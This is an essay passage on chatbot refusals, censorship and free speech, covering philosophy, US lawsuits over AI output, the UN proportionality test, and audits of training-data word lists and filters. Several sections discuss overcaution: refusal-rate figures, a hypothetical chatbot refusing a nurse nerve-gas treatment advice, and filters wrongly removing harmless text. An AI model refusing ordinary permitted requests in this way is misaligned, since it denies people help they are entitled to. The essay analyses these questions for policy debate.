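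It also matters who loses something through a restriction. A refusal can affect a user who wants help saying something or a reader who wants information, and a training filter can affect an author whose text the developer left out. Two classic accounts of why speech deserves protection help to compare their claims. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion harms everyone else. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to correct an error, and if it is false, they lose the clearer understanding of the truth that comes from seeing it challenged. T. M. Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) argues from autonomy that people are entitled to judge for themselves what to believe and which reasons to act on, so a state may not silence a speaker merely because listeners might be convinced.

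The user who wants help speaking has the weakest complaint, because she can still write the text herself. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, mentions the idea that a censor not only suppresses speech but also claims the authority to disallow it. A chatbot that declines to draft a speech doesn't forbid anyone to give it. The refusal is a greater loss for someone who writes with difficulty or in a second language.

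Mill and Scanlon both give more support to the reader. As TechFreedom argued, the reader's claim doesn't depend on the chatbot having rights. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology trade group NetChoice, gave the example of Aristotle, who is dead and has no First Amendment rights, though an American still has the right to read him.

Scanlon's account also limits what the reader can demand. He imagined an inventor who finds a way to make nerve gas in an ordinary kitchen, and thought the state could stop him from handing out the recipe because it gives people a means to do harm rather than a reason to consider. A reader therefore has a much stronger complaint about a missing political argument than about a missing recipe. That complaint is easier to make against a government than against a developer, since Scanlon was asking what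 states may prohibit. But Mill also worried about private pressure, and thought that society's own tyranny could be "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression".

An author left out of the training data can still publish, and her text stays online. Most authors never asked to be included, and she has no more right to be in the corpus than to be stocked by a particular bookshop. If a filter removed her text by mistake, Cohen and Cohen wouldn't call it censorship, because they think censorship has to be intentional.

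A writer whose work is excluded could have suffered what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which people give someone's word less credit because of prejudice about who she is. Cohen and Cohen answer that a rule excluding everyone equally doesn't wrong anyone in this way. Their answer doesn't cover a filter that makes more mistakes about some groups than others. If a filter drops health advice written by sex workers, both the writers and the readers who needed the advice have a grievance.

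### When a few companies control access

The right to exclude looks weaker when a handful of companies control most people's access to most information. Cohen and Cohen test their view on an extreme case in which every shopping mall and every major platform conspires to shut out people who campaign for, say, women's reproductive rights. They agree that this would be unjust, but they still want critics to show why the state should force the owners to let the campaigners in, when people can protest and boycott. If no other venue were left, they think the state might have to act, perhaps by paying for a new one out of taxes.

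They also accept exceptions in emergencies, which they expect to be very rare. A skier caught in an avalanche may break into a locked cabin, and platforms might similarly have to carry warnings of an alien invasion.

The equivalent of a public venue would be a publicly funded model, and Swiss public institutions have already built one, Apertus. Users can also switch to open-weight models. But these alternatives help only if their restrictions differ. Most of the developers in Klyman's comparison banned misinformation or disinformation, so companies can adopt similar rules without conspiring.

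A substitute also helps only people who know they need one. People banned from Facebook know they have been banned, and a user who gets an open refusal can try another chatbot. But if someone asks for the arguments on both sides of a question and the model leaves out the strongest one, she has no reason to look elsewhere. The substitution objection is therefore a much better defense of open refusals than of silent omissions.

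Cohen and Cohen themselves say that censorship comes in degrees, depending on how many people it affects, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long. By that measure, a rule in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users censors far more than the same rule at a small magazine. That is a good reason to ask the chatbot's developer for a better justification, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

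Messina's worry about state power is the best remaining reply. If a law required chatbots to be neutral, officials would decide what neutrality meant, and those officials might include someone like Missouri's attorney general, who objected when chatbots ranked Donald Trump low. Howard would let officials urge companies to moderate but not force them to, a distinction that is hard to maintain when the same officials can sue.

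### Where American courts stand

U.S. courts have supported companies' moderation more than the output of AI models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate political content. It did so on technical grounds, but indicated that the First Amendment protects moderation. According to Techdirt, a technology policy site, the Florida judge repeated this point in June 2026 and sent the case to trial.

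In August, a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it, according to the summary in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticised the ruling. If other courts applied that distinction to AI, a chatbot's refusals might have more protection than its answers.

No court has settled whether a model's output is speech. Judge Anne Conway addressed the question most directly in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots. The company compared its chatbots to other protected media, but Conway said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" and that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were, Courthouse News reported. She did let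 the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to the Free Speech Center.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what a model may say. The case settled before it could set a binding precedent. The dispute has since returned in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The suit claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

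A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans tools that let users make realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free-speech grounds. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 2 October, in the latest appeal ruling, a federal court put the law on hold while the suit continues. The order doesn't decide whether the images are protected speech. xAI says its image tool already has "rigorous protections" against making them, so the company is challenging a legal duty to do roughly what it says it does voluntarily.

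xAI has also claimed protection for the way it builds its models. In a suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, it called developing a model an "expressive act" and objected that the state would make it change its training data and system prompts, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The court didn't reach that question before pausing enforcement, which both sides had requested because legislators might replace the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* explains. At the Internet Caucus panel, Barthold defended a similar view, saying that even a model's sense of humour reflects an expressive choice. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thought that many of a developer's decisions aren't expressive at all.

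California asks for less, requiring developers since January 2026 to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they train on. A trial court refused to block the law at xAI's request, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, and xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has sided with the state, arguing that accurate information about a commercial product helps users and that the law doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Even if California wins, the summaries may not reveal what data developers removed.

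## The view that a test can tell ethics from censorship

Ball and Hackemann agree with Wang and Göksel that all alignment suppresses or changes some of a model's output, and that the same methods can serve any purpose. They compare alignment with nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and the atomic bomb. People can tell those two apart, and Ball and Hackemann think we can often tell a legitimate use of alignment from a misuse. Their paper won an award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a news item from LMU, the Munich university where both work.

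They worry about manipulation as well as censorship. Censorship withholds information, while manipulation distorts it to suit whoever controls the model. Elon Musk, for example, disliked some of Grok's answers on left-wing violence and non-binary genders and publicly promised to "fix" them. Grok later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

Some libertarians would go further and stop alignment research altogether. They think jailbreaks protect freedom, much as virtual private networks (VPNs) help people get around internet censorship, so researchers shouldn't try to eliminate them. Ball and Hackemann reply that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and they cite reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots. This is a good argument for having safeguards, but it doesn't fully answer the point about jailbreaks, because a method that makes a model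 impossible to jailbreak would enforce a ban on discussing a massacre just as firmly as a ban on explaining how to make bombs.

Others think the warning is exaggerated because a government that wants to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, while courts and constitutions protect free speech in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann answer that legal protection depends on a strong rule of law and on the state's ability to check what models do. In the United States, the First Amendment might even protect a company that manipulates its own model. The point about bans is also weaker than it looks, because people notice a blocked chatbot more easily than omissions in an approved one's answers.

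The paper's proposed remedies are independent audits of training data and alignment policies, education for users, more honest reflection by researchers, and competition among models, which Fisher and colleagues had called "neutrality through diversity". Audits won't help much if the developer is beyond the auditors' reach or the government is the censor. Ball and Hackemann therefore also want standard tests that outsiders can run without a developer's cooperation. But whoever designs such a test has to decide which refusals should count against a model.

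### What counts as misuse

Their criterion has two parts. Aligning a model is clearly misuse if it does either of these things:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

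They mean this to pick out cases that count as misuse even under the strictest definition. A restriction that meets neither condition could still be bad.

The part about private interests needs careful reading, because almost every rule a company makes serves the company. A developer that blocks sexual images of children to avoid prosecution protects itself, but not at its users' expense. Musk's changes to Grok fit the criterion much better, since one owner's opinions shaped answers for millions of people. Yet when Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) scored eight companies' models on their "free-speech culture", Grok 4 came first, with 65% of the possible points. Both judgments can be right, because a chatbot that will discuss almost anything can still slant what it says.

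Few people think freedom of expression protects death threats, so the part about human rights is incomplete without a way to tell permissible limits on expression from violations, and international law has one.

### The proportionality test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. It also lets states limit that freedom, but only under certain conditions, which the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains. The Committee is the group of experts that monitors the treaty. A limit has to meet three conditions, usually known as the three-part test. For short, we can call them the proportionality test, after the last one:

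1. **Legality.** The state must set the limit in a public law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The law can't give officials unlimited discretion.
2. **Legitimate aim.** The limit must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim will do.
3. **Necessity and proportionality.** The limit must be able to achieve its aim, must be the least intrusive measure that could, and must be in proportion to the interest at stake.

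The state must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and a specific threat. A government that bans advertising in one language to protect another fails the test if it could have protected the second language without restricting speech. But the Committee accepted Canada's decision to move a teacher to a job outside the classroom after he had published material hostile to a religious community. The decision protected children of that faith, and he could still publish.

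The treaty binds states, not companies, although states must protect people from private interference with their freedom of expression where the right can apply between private parties. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover companies but aren't binding. Kaye (2018), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, written when he was the UN's independent expert on free expression, argued that internet companies should still hold their own rules to the standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy. He argued that this would also help them resist governments, because a company that follows human rights law is better placed to demand that a state does too. Douek (2019), in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech*, recalls that the idea had been "fairly out of the mainstream" until then. But the idea soon gained ground. In October 2025, the UN's expert and three regional counterparts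 extended it to AI in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which asks companies that build or deploy AI to comply with the Guiding Principles.

A developer can't pass a law, so Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept a public and detailed written policy instead. The legitimate aims stay the same. To show necessity, a developer would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. A social media company might try a warning label or an age limit, while a chatbot could answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous step.

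When they applied the test to eight companies' rules on hate speech, no company came close to passing it in full. xAI had no such rules. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI said precisely which groups it protected. Google told users not to engage in "hatred or hate speech" but didn't define either term. None of the seven stated which legitimate aim its rules served, although Google, Anthropic and Meta had committed to human rights standards.

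Four of the seven got full marks for necessity, which seems generous. The marks rested largely on evidence that the companies were trying to reduce refusals. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused under 2% of the time on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. That improvement doesn't show that Meta's rule on hate speech is the least restrictive one that would work.

The test also fits chatbots less well than social media. A post goes out to the public, while a chatbot answers one person, who can explain what she wants and ask again. So the same sentence can be more dangerous in a post than in a chat.

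### Six possible marks of censorship

The proportionality test takes a lot of work, so people often look for a single feature that would identify censorship. Six features come up repeatedly, and each is a reason to suspect censorship but not enough to prove it.

**Who restricts.** A rule is not necessarily censorship because a government imposed it, though such rules seem more suspicious than those a company chose. Kaye, for example, accepts that states can properly require companies to remove images of child sexual abuse. It can also be hard to say who made a rule. In 2024, Google's Gemini said that some experts had characterised the Indian prime minister's policies as fascist. According to Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, the government accused Google of breaking its rules and issued an advisory requiring companies to get clearance before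 launching AI models. If a company makes its chatbot more cautious after a warning like that, the company and the government are both responsible for the restriction.

Wang and Göksel define censorship as intentional, but many intentional restrictions are harmless. Developers routinely remove personal information, such as home addresses, from training data to protect people's privacy. Restrictions can also do harm when nobody intends them. Ball and Hackemann describe research in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese. The developers hadn't planned this, but the models had learned from Chinese text that the government had already shaped.

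**Viewpoint.** Whether a rule favours one side is an unreliable test for censorship, even though it looks like the clearest sign. Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. That rule is one-sided, since it leaves everyone free to argue against such hatred. Looking only for one-sided rules would also miss some censorship, such as a ban on every mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which silences the government's defenders as well as its critics.

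A restriction isn't necessarily censorship just because the content it forbids would cause no serious harm. Poetry is harmless, for example, but a bank isn't censoring it when its customer-service chatbot refuses to discuss it. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues think strict controls are often appropriate for chatbots with a narrow job, because people don't go to them to explore ideas. The same refusal from ChatGPT would be much harder to defend.

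**Concealment.** Secret rules are hard to challenge, and Kaye says that a restriction a state adopts secretly fails the condition of legality. Hiding a rule is far more suspicious than hiding the technical details of its enforcement, because a developer that explains exactly how it trained a model to block dangerous content may help people get past the block. The developer can avoid most of this risk by publishing the rule and keeping the technical details secret. For example, a company can announce that its chatbot won't help anyone make nerve gas without releasing the prompts it used to train the filter.

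**Lack of appeal or alternatives.** Suppose every developer refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, and none of them hears appeals. The rule works because a user who wants the instructions can't get them from another developer. For most other content, appeals are valuable because filters make mistakes. Kaye favours an independent "social media council", modelled on the councils that hear complaints about newspapers. A similar council could hear complaints about chatbots.

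### Five cases

The table applies the proportionality test to five restrictions, and then asks whether each one is clearly misuse by Ball and Hackemann's criterion.

| Restriction | Clear, public rule? | Legitimate aim? | Necessary and proportionate? | Clearly misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses instructions for making a chemical weapon | Yes, if the developer publishes it | Yes, other people's lives and national security | Yes, if it still answers ordinary chemistry questions | No |
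| An image generator refuses to make sexual images of children | Yes, if the developer publishes it | Yes, children's rights | Yes | No |
| A word list meant for pornography also removes sexual-health pages from training data | Only if the developer publishes the list | Perhaps, for the pornography, but not for the health pages | No, if a more accurate filter is practical | No, if it was a mistake |
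| A government bars chatbots from criticising its president | Often vague | No, though officials may claim public order | No | Yes |
| A chatbot refuses to write hateful speech that is a crime in one country and legal in another | Depends on the policy | Usually, other people's rights | Depends on the speech and where the user is | Unclear |

The rules on weapons and on sexual images of children pass the test easily, but a company can still enforce a good rule badly. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, officials must respect proportionality both when they write a law and when they apply it. By that standard, enforcement would be disproportionate if a chatbot refused to tell a nurse how to treat nerve-gas poisoning, or if an image generator blocked diagrams for a paediatrics textbook.

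It's hard to call the word list misuse by a powerful actor, because nobody at the company wants to hide the clinic's page on genital warts and nobody profits from its loss. The list can still fail the proportionality test. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, a classifier that reviewed the documents flagged by a blocklist roughly halved the share of documents removed. A developer able to run a second check like that would struggle to show that a bare word list was the least intrusive option. The verdict could change as technology improves, because a crude filter is easier to excuse when nothing better is available.

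The ban on criticising a president has a real counterpart. Anzabi reports that in July 2025 a Turkish court, citing public order, blocked access to Grok content it considered insulting to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Public order is on the list of legitimate aims, so a government can always claim it. But the UN Human Rights Committee considers all public figures, including heads of state, legitimate subjects of criticism and political opposition, and says that insulting one isn't enough to justify a penalty. A threat to kill the president would be different, because the law protects everyone from threats. A ban on criticism also meets the second part of Ball and Hackemann's criterion, since it serves the president at the expense of everyone who might want to judge him.

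Hate speech is the hardest of the five. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance that distinguishes criminal speech, speech that might justify a lawsuit or a fine, and speech that is merely intolerant. Under the plan, whether speech is criminal depends on six factors: the social and political context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form, how widely the speech spreads, and how likely it is to cause harm. All six count against a politician who calls for attacks on a minority during a riot, but hardly any count against a student who asks a chatbot for an example of racist propaganda to analyse in an essay. Someone who asks for fifty racist slogans to post that evening is much closer to the politician.

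Because the two countries' laws differ, a developer could refuse only in the country where the speech is a crime, as internet companies already limit some removals to one country. Ball and Hackemann warn that developers may instead apply the strictest country's rules to everybody, because that's cheaper than maintaining separate versions. That would be hard to justify as the least intrusive option. If the strict law violates human rights, the company should still respect those rights as far as it can under the Guiding Principles, and it may have to choose between paying a fine and leaving the country.

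### Whether the judge's culture decides the result

Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. They say that judgments about such cases, including scientific judgments, will always reflect the background of whoever makes them. A critic could go further and say the whole test is one culture's list of taboos written in legal language.

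The UN Human Rights Committee has safeguards against this. It says restrictions meant to protect public morals can't rest on a single tradition, and it refuses to give governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning some leeway to judge what their own society needs. These safeguards are incomplete, because the Committee's members also have backgrounds that can influence their judgment.

In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted Finland's restrictions on broadcasts about homosexuality, partly because public morals vary so widely. When its members drafted the Committee's current guidance in 2011, they agreed that later decisions had superseded the passage they had planned to quote from that case. A critic of the test can say that the members' verdicts changed with their culture. A defender can reply that the test helped them see that a majority's discomfort isn't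 a threat to anyone. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Governments agree on the wording of the test. In July 2026, the UN Human Rights Council unanimously adopted a resolution that repeats the principles of lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026). But endorsing a principle in Geneva is much easier for a government than letting people mock its leader at home.

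The cultural objection is much stronger for rules on hate speech than for bans on criticising rulers. A government might say that its people value respect for leaders more than foreigners do. But if it punishes anyone who disagrees, nobody can find out whether that's true, and people's silence isn't evidence that they accept the ban.

The proportionality test helps with more than the easy cases. It gives the expected answer on weapons, sexual images of children and criticism of a president. A careless word list also fails the test, even though no one meant any harm and many people would never think to call it a violation of anyone's rights. The test also rules out some answers on hate speech. The UN Human Rights Committee, for instance, rejects most blasphemy laws because showing disrespect for a religion isn't the same as inciting hatred against its followers.

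In the remaining cases, people can use the test to identify the facts they need, such as how far the speech will spread and how likely it is to lead to violence. Two fair-minded judges could agree on those facts and still disagree about how much abuse a minority should have to tolerate so that others can speak freely.

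## What word lists and filters remove from training data

The damage a careless word list does depends on how much harmless text it removes. Researchers have studied this most closely for a list that began at Shutterstock, a stock photograph company. In the introduction to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), Shutterstock's staff explain that they use the list to keep obscene words out of search suggestions and recommendations. They chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They admit that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and they invite anyone to add words.

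The list suits a search box, where mistakes do very little harm because someone whose search term isn't suggested can still type it in full.

In 2019, the builders of C4 used the list much more broadly, removing every page that contained any word on it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced C4 and a language model called T5, gives the practical reason that much of the web's text was unlikely to help a model translate, summarise or answer questions. It lists offensive language as one example, along with placeholder text and computer code, so the builders seem to have regarded obscenity as a kind of clutter. They also removed every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in code and rare in ordinary writing.

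### What the list removed from C4

For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated C4 with and without the word list and kept every other filter the same, so the list alone accounts for the difference between the two versions. They counted the text in tokens (here, words and punctuation marks).

| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
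| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 with the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text.

To find out what these documents were about, Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

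The other 69% included some groups of hate speech, which C4's builders also wanted to remove. Vocabulary is also only a rough guide to content, since a group of medical pages can include an abusive rant about doctors. The list clearly removed a great deal of ordinary writing, but the result doesn't give an exact error rate.

Dodge and colleagues also tested 22 expressions for groups of people, including words for race, religion and sexual orientation. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind C4's builders wanted to remove, but wrongly removing more than a fifth is still a poor record, especially when the mistakes affect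 a minority.

### Why long documents suffer most

The removed documents were more than three times as long, on average, as the ones that stayed. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each word in a document has the same small probability *p* of being on the list, and that the words are independent of each other. The chance that all *n* words are acceptable is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the rule removes the document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, the results are:

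| Length of document | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 200 words | 2% |
| 1,000 words | 10% |
| 5,000 words | 39% |
| 20,000 words | 86% |

The independence assumption is unrealistic because a page that uses one obscene word is likely to use another, and a crime novel contains more of them than a knitting manual. If the listed words cluster on certain pages, fewer pages contain any, so the formula overstates the losses among long documents. Subject matter could also explain some of the difference in length, because pornographic stories can be long. But a longer document still has more words that could match the list.

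A filter that removes every text containing a listed word is much more likely to remove a 5,000-word medical guide than a 20-word comment, even though one listed word may tell us a lot about the comment and almost nothing about the guide. Developers can avoid most of this problem by limiting the share of listed words in a text instead of banning them outright. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that the builders of the ROOTS corpus did something similar, removing texts with a high ratio of words associated with pornographic spam.

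### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also checked whether the list removed some dialects of English more often than others. Nobody could identify who wrote so many pages, so they used an existing program that estimates dialect from vocabulary. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets, using each tweet's location and census figures on race and ethnicity. The list removed 42% of the documents that the program classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

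One likely cause is that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it. The list includes a spelling of a racial slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, and a program that matches words exactly can't distinguish a friendly greeting from an insult.

Later work supports the general pattern but casts some doubt on the 42% figure. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect program and counted 447,032 documents it associated with African American English in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read a sample of these documents. They found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, with the lowest share where the program's confidence was highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The high removal rate therefore applies to pages that the program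 associates with African American English, many of which are spam.

Deas and colleagues also found that the list partly worked as its users intended. The annotators judged more of the texts in the unfiltered version to be inappropriate or stereotyped. But they considered 28.9% of the texts that passed the filter inappropriate for a model to produce, and some of these contained obscenities misspelt or disguised with asterisks. The exact figure is uncertain because the annotators rarely agreed about what was inappropriate.

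The program classed only 0.11% of C4's documents as African American English without the word list, and 0.07% with it. The dialect was already scarce before filtering, so dropping the list would help only a little. Deas and colleagues suggest that a developer's choice of sources may matter more.

Word lists also protect some groups better than others. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch. A preliminary word filter accounted for 37.4% of the hate speech against Black people that the system caught, compared with 6.1% for Jews and 8.6% for Muslims. The researchers think the difference comes from one notorious slur. The audit covered chat moderation, but a word list for training data has the same weakness. It works best on text that contains well-known slurs and misses politely worded calls to expel a group.

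### Quality filters remove much more

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data. Some developers use trusted collections such as Wikipedia or start from pages that people have recommended on Reddit. Others filter with quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists or banned web addresses. A few ask people to help choose or label text, and some say only that they follow their own safety policy.

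Developers now disclose less about these choices. After researchers criticised the contents of training data in 2021, several developers published their methods and the resulting data. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but doesn't describe them.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on web pages containing about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia entries, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

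| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
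| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The quality classifiers removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions, while none of the filters for taboo content removed more than 4.2%. The quality classifiers also removed more mentions of men than of women, whereas the word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women, although the difference for Perspective is tiny.

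Taboo filters remove some mentions of women because they remove pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A developer who wants to exclude pornography may accept this loss, but the training data will then mention women less often.

The quality classifiers were also bad at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia-based one kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful.

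Quality classifiers also give some groups of writers lower scores than others. *AboutMe* (2024) matched web pages with their creators' descriptions of themselves. Dropping the 10% of pages that scored lowest on a copy of the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3 would have removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality classifiers tested.

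Filters meant to keep only English text removed pages from some regions more often than others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because such filters can mistake the names of foreign people and places for another language. But the researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores, and pages by individuals did slightly better than pages by organisations.

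### What people would have kept

A 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues compared two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrails with human judgment. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged.

These figures don't show that filters are wrong nine times out of ten, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than usual. Two students also can't represent everyone who might be affected, and they disagreed with each other about 15% of the sentences. The researchers asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is sensible but differs from asking whether the text is toxic.

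The filters flagged some text that the student annotators wanted to keep and missed some that they wanted to remove. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for their practical information, such as the one about warts, and 54 because they expressed a political view. One of the political sentences accused the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. The students also marked 41 sentences for removal for treating sex workers as commodities. All four filters missed one of these, an advertisement for webcam performers.

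Stranisci and colleagues also found that Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. All three guardrails likewise flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people, and women more often than men.

The researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The 76.8% is therefore the list's rate among flagged sentences about transgender people, not the chance that it will flag any given sentence about a transgender person. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. At least one filter flags 100 sentences about the first group, and the word list flags 77 of those. At least one filter flags 200 sentences about the second group, and the word list flags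 97 of those. The list's rate among flagged sentences is higher for the first group (77% against 48.5%), but it removes more sentences about the second. The audit's figures suggest that the list treats the groups differently, but we can't use them to work out how much text about each group it would remove from the web.

The most extreme figures are for Central America. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning people from there, compared with 26.2% for other regions, and Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3%. The audit doesn't report how many of these sentences there were, only that each region in the analysis had at least 50. But Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them, which must be at least one sentence, so allowing for rounding, there must have been at least 400.

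A few hundred sentences would be enough if they came from hundreds of unrelated pages. But if most came from a few pornographic or dating sites that repeat a nationality in every line, we would learn about those sites rather than about Central Americans. This seems quite likely given the 99.3% rate on a single word list, though we can't confirm it from the audit. The researchers accounted for sentences coming from the same page when they measured how often the systems agreed, but they treated every sentence as independent when they calculated margins of error for the groups.

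### Whether classifiers cure the problem

Classifiers can take context into account, but they have often learned some of the same associations as word lists. The audit measured agreement between Shutterstock's list, which ignores context, and three guardrails, which are large language models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the list scored about 0.5 with two of the guardrails.

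Classifiers can also be biased against dialects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* had already decided against using classifiers on the text of pages to find adult content, out of concern that they would remove too much writing by minorities.

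In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote short statements of the views they wanted to exclude, such as a white supremacist slogan. They then used a language model to calculate how likely each statement was to follow an excerpt from the beginning of a page. If a statement was a likely continuation, the page probably expressed similar views. This method can catch racist writing that contains no slurs.

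Eleven people at their company then checked a sample. Of the pages that the method proposed to remove, 9.43% were harmful and 83.16% were harmless. Another 5.86% either discussed hateful views without endorsing them or argued against them. The method was still useful, since only 0.66% of the pages it proposed to keep were harmful. Most of the pages it proposed to remove were harmless mainly because harmful pages are rare.

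A developer can reduce these errors by training a classifier for the text at hand. Arnett and colleagues were working with old books and newspapers. In one collection, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. An existing toxicity classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". They had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, label about two million samples for five kinds of bias or violence, and used some of these labels to train a new classifier. The new classifier suits historical text better, but it can reproduce Llama 3.1's tendencies, including its high sensitivity to any description of violence.

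They plan to use the scores to keep mildly offensive texts with a content warning and have a model rewrite the worst ones. A warning is much less drastic than deletion because it keeps the information. Rewriting seems more dangerous for historical material, because a model trained on cleaned-up newspapers could learn that the past was kinder than it was. Ball and Hackemann's worry about manipulation applies here, even though the aim is harmless.

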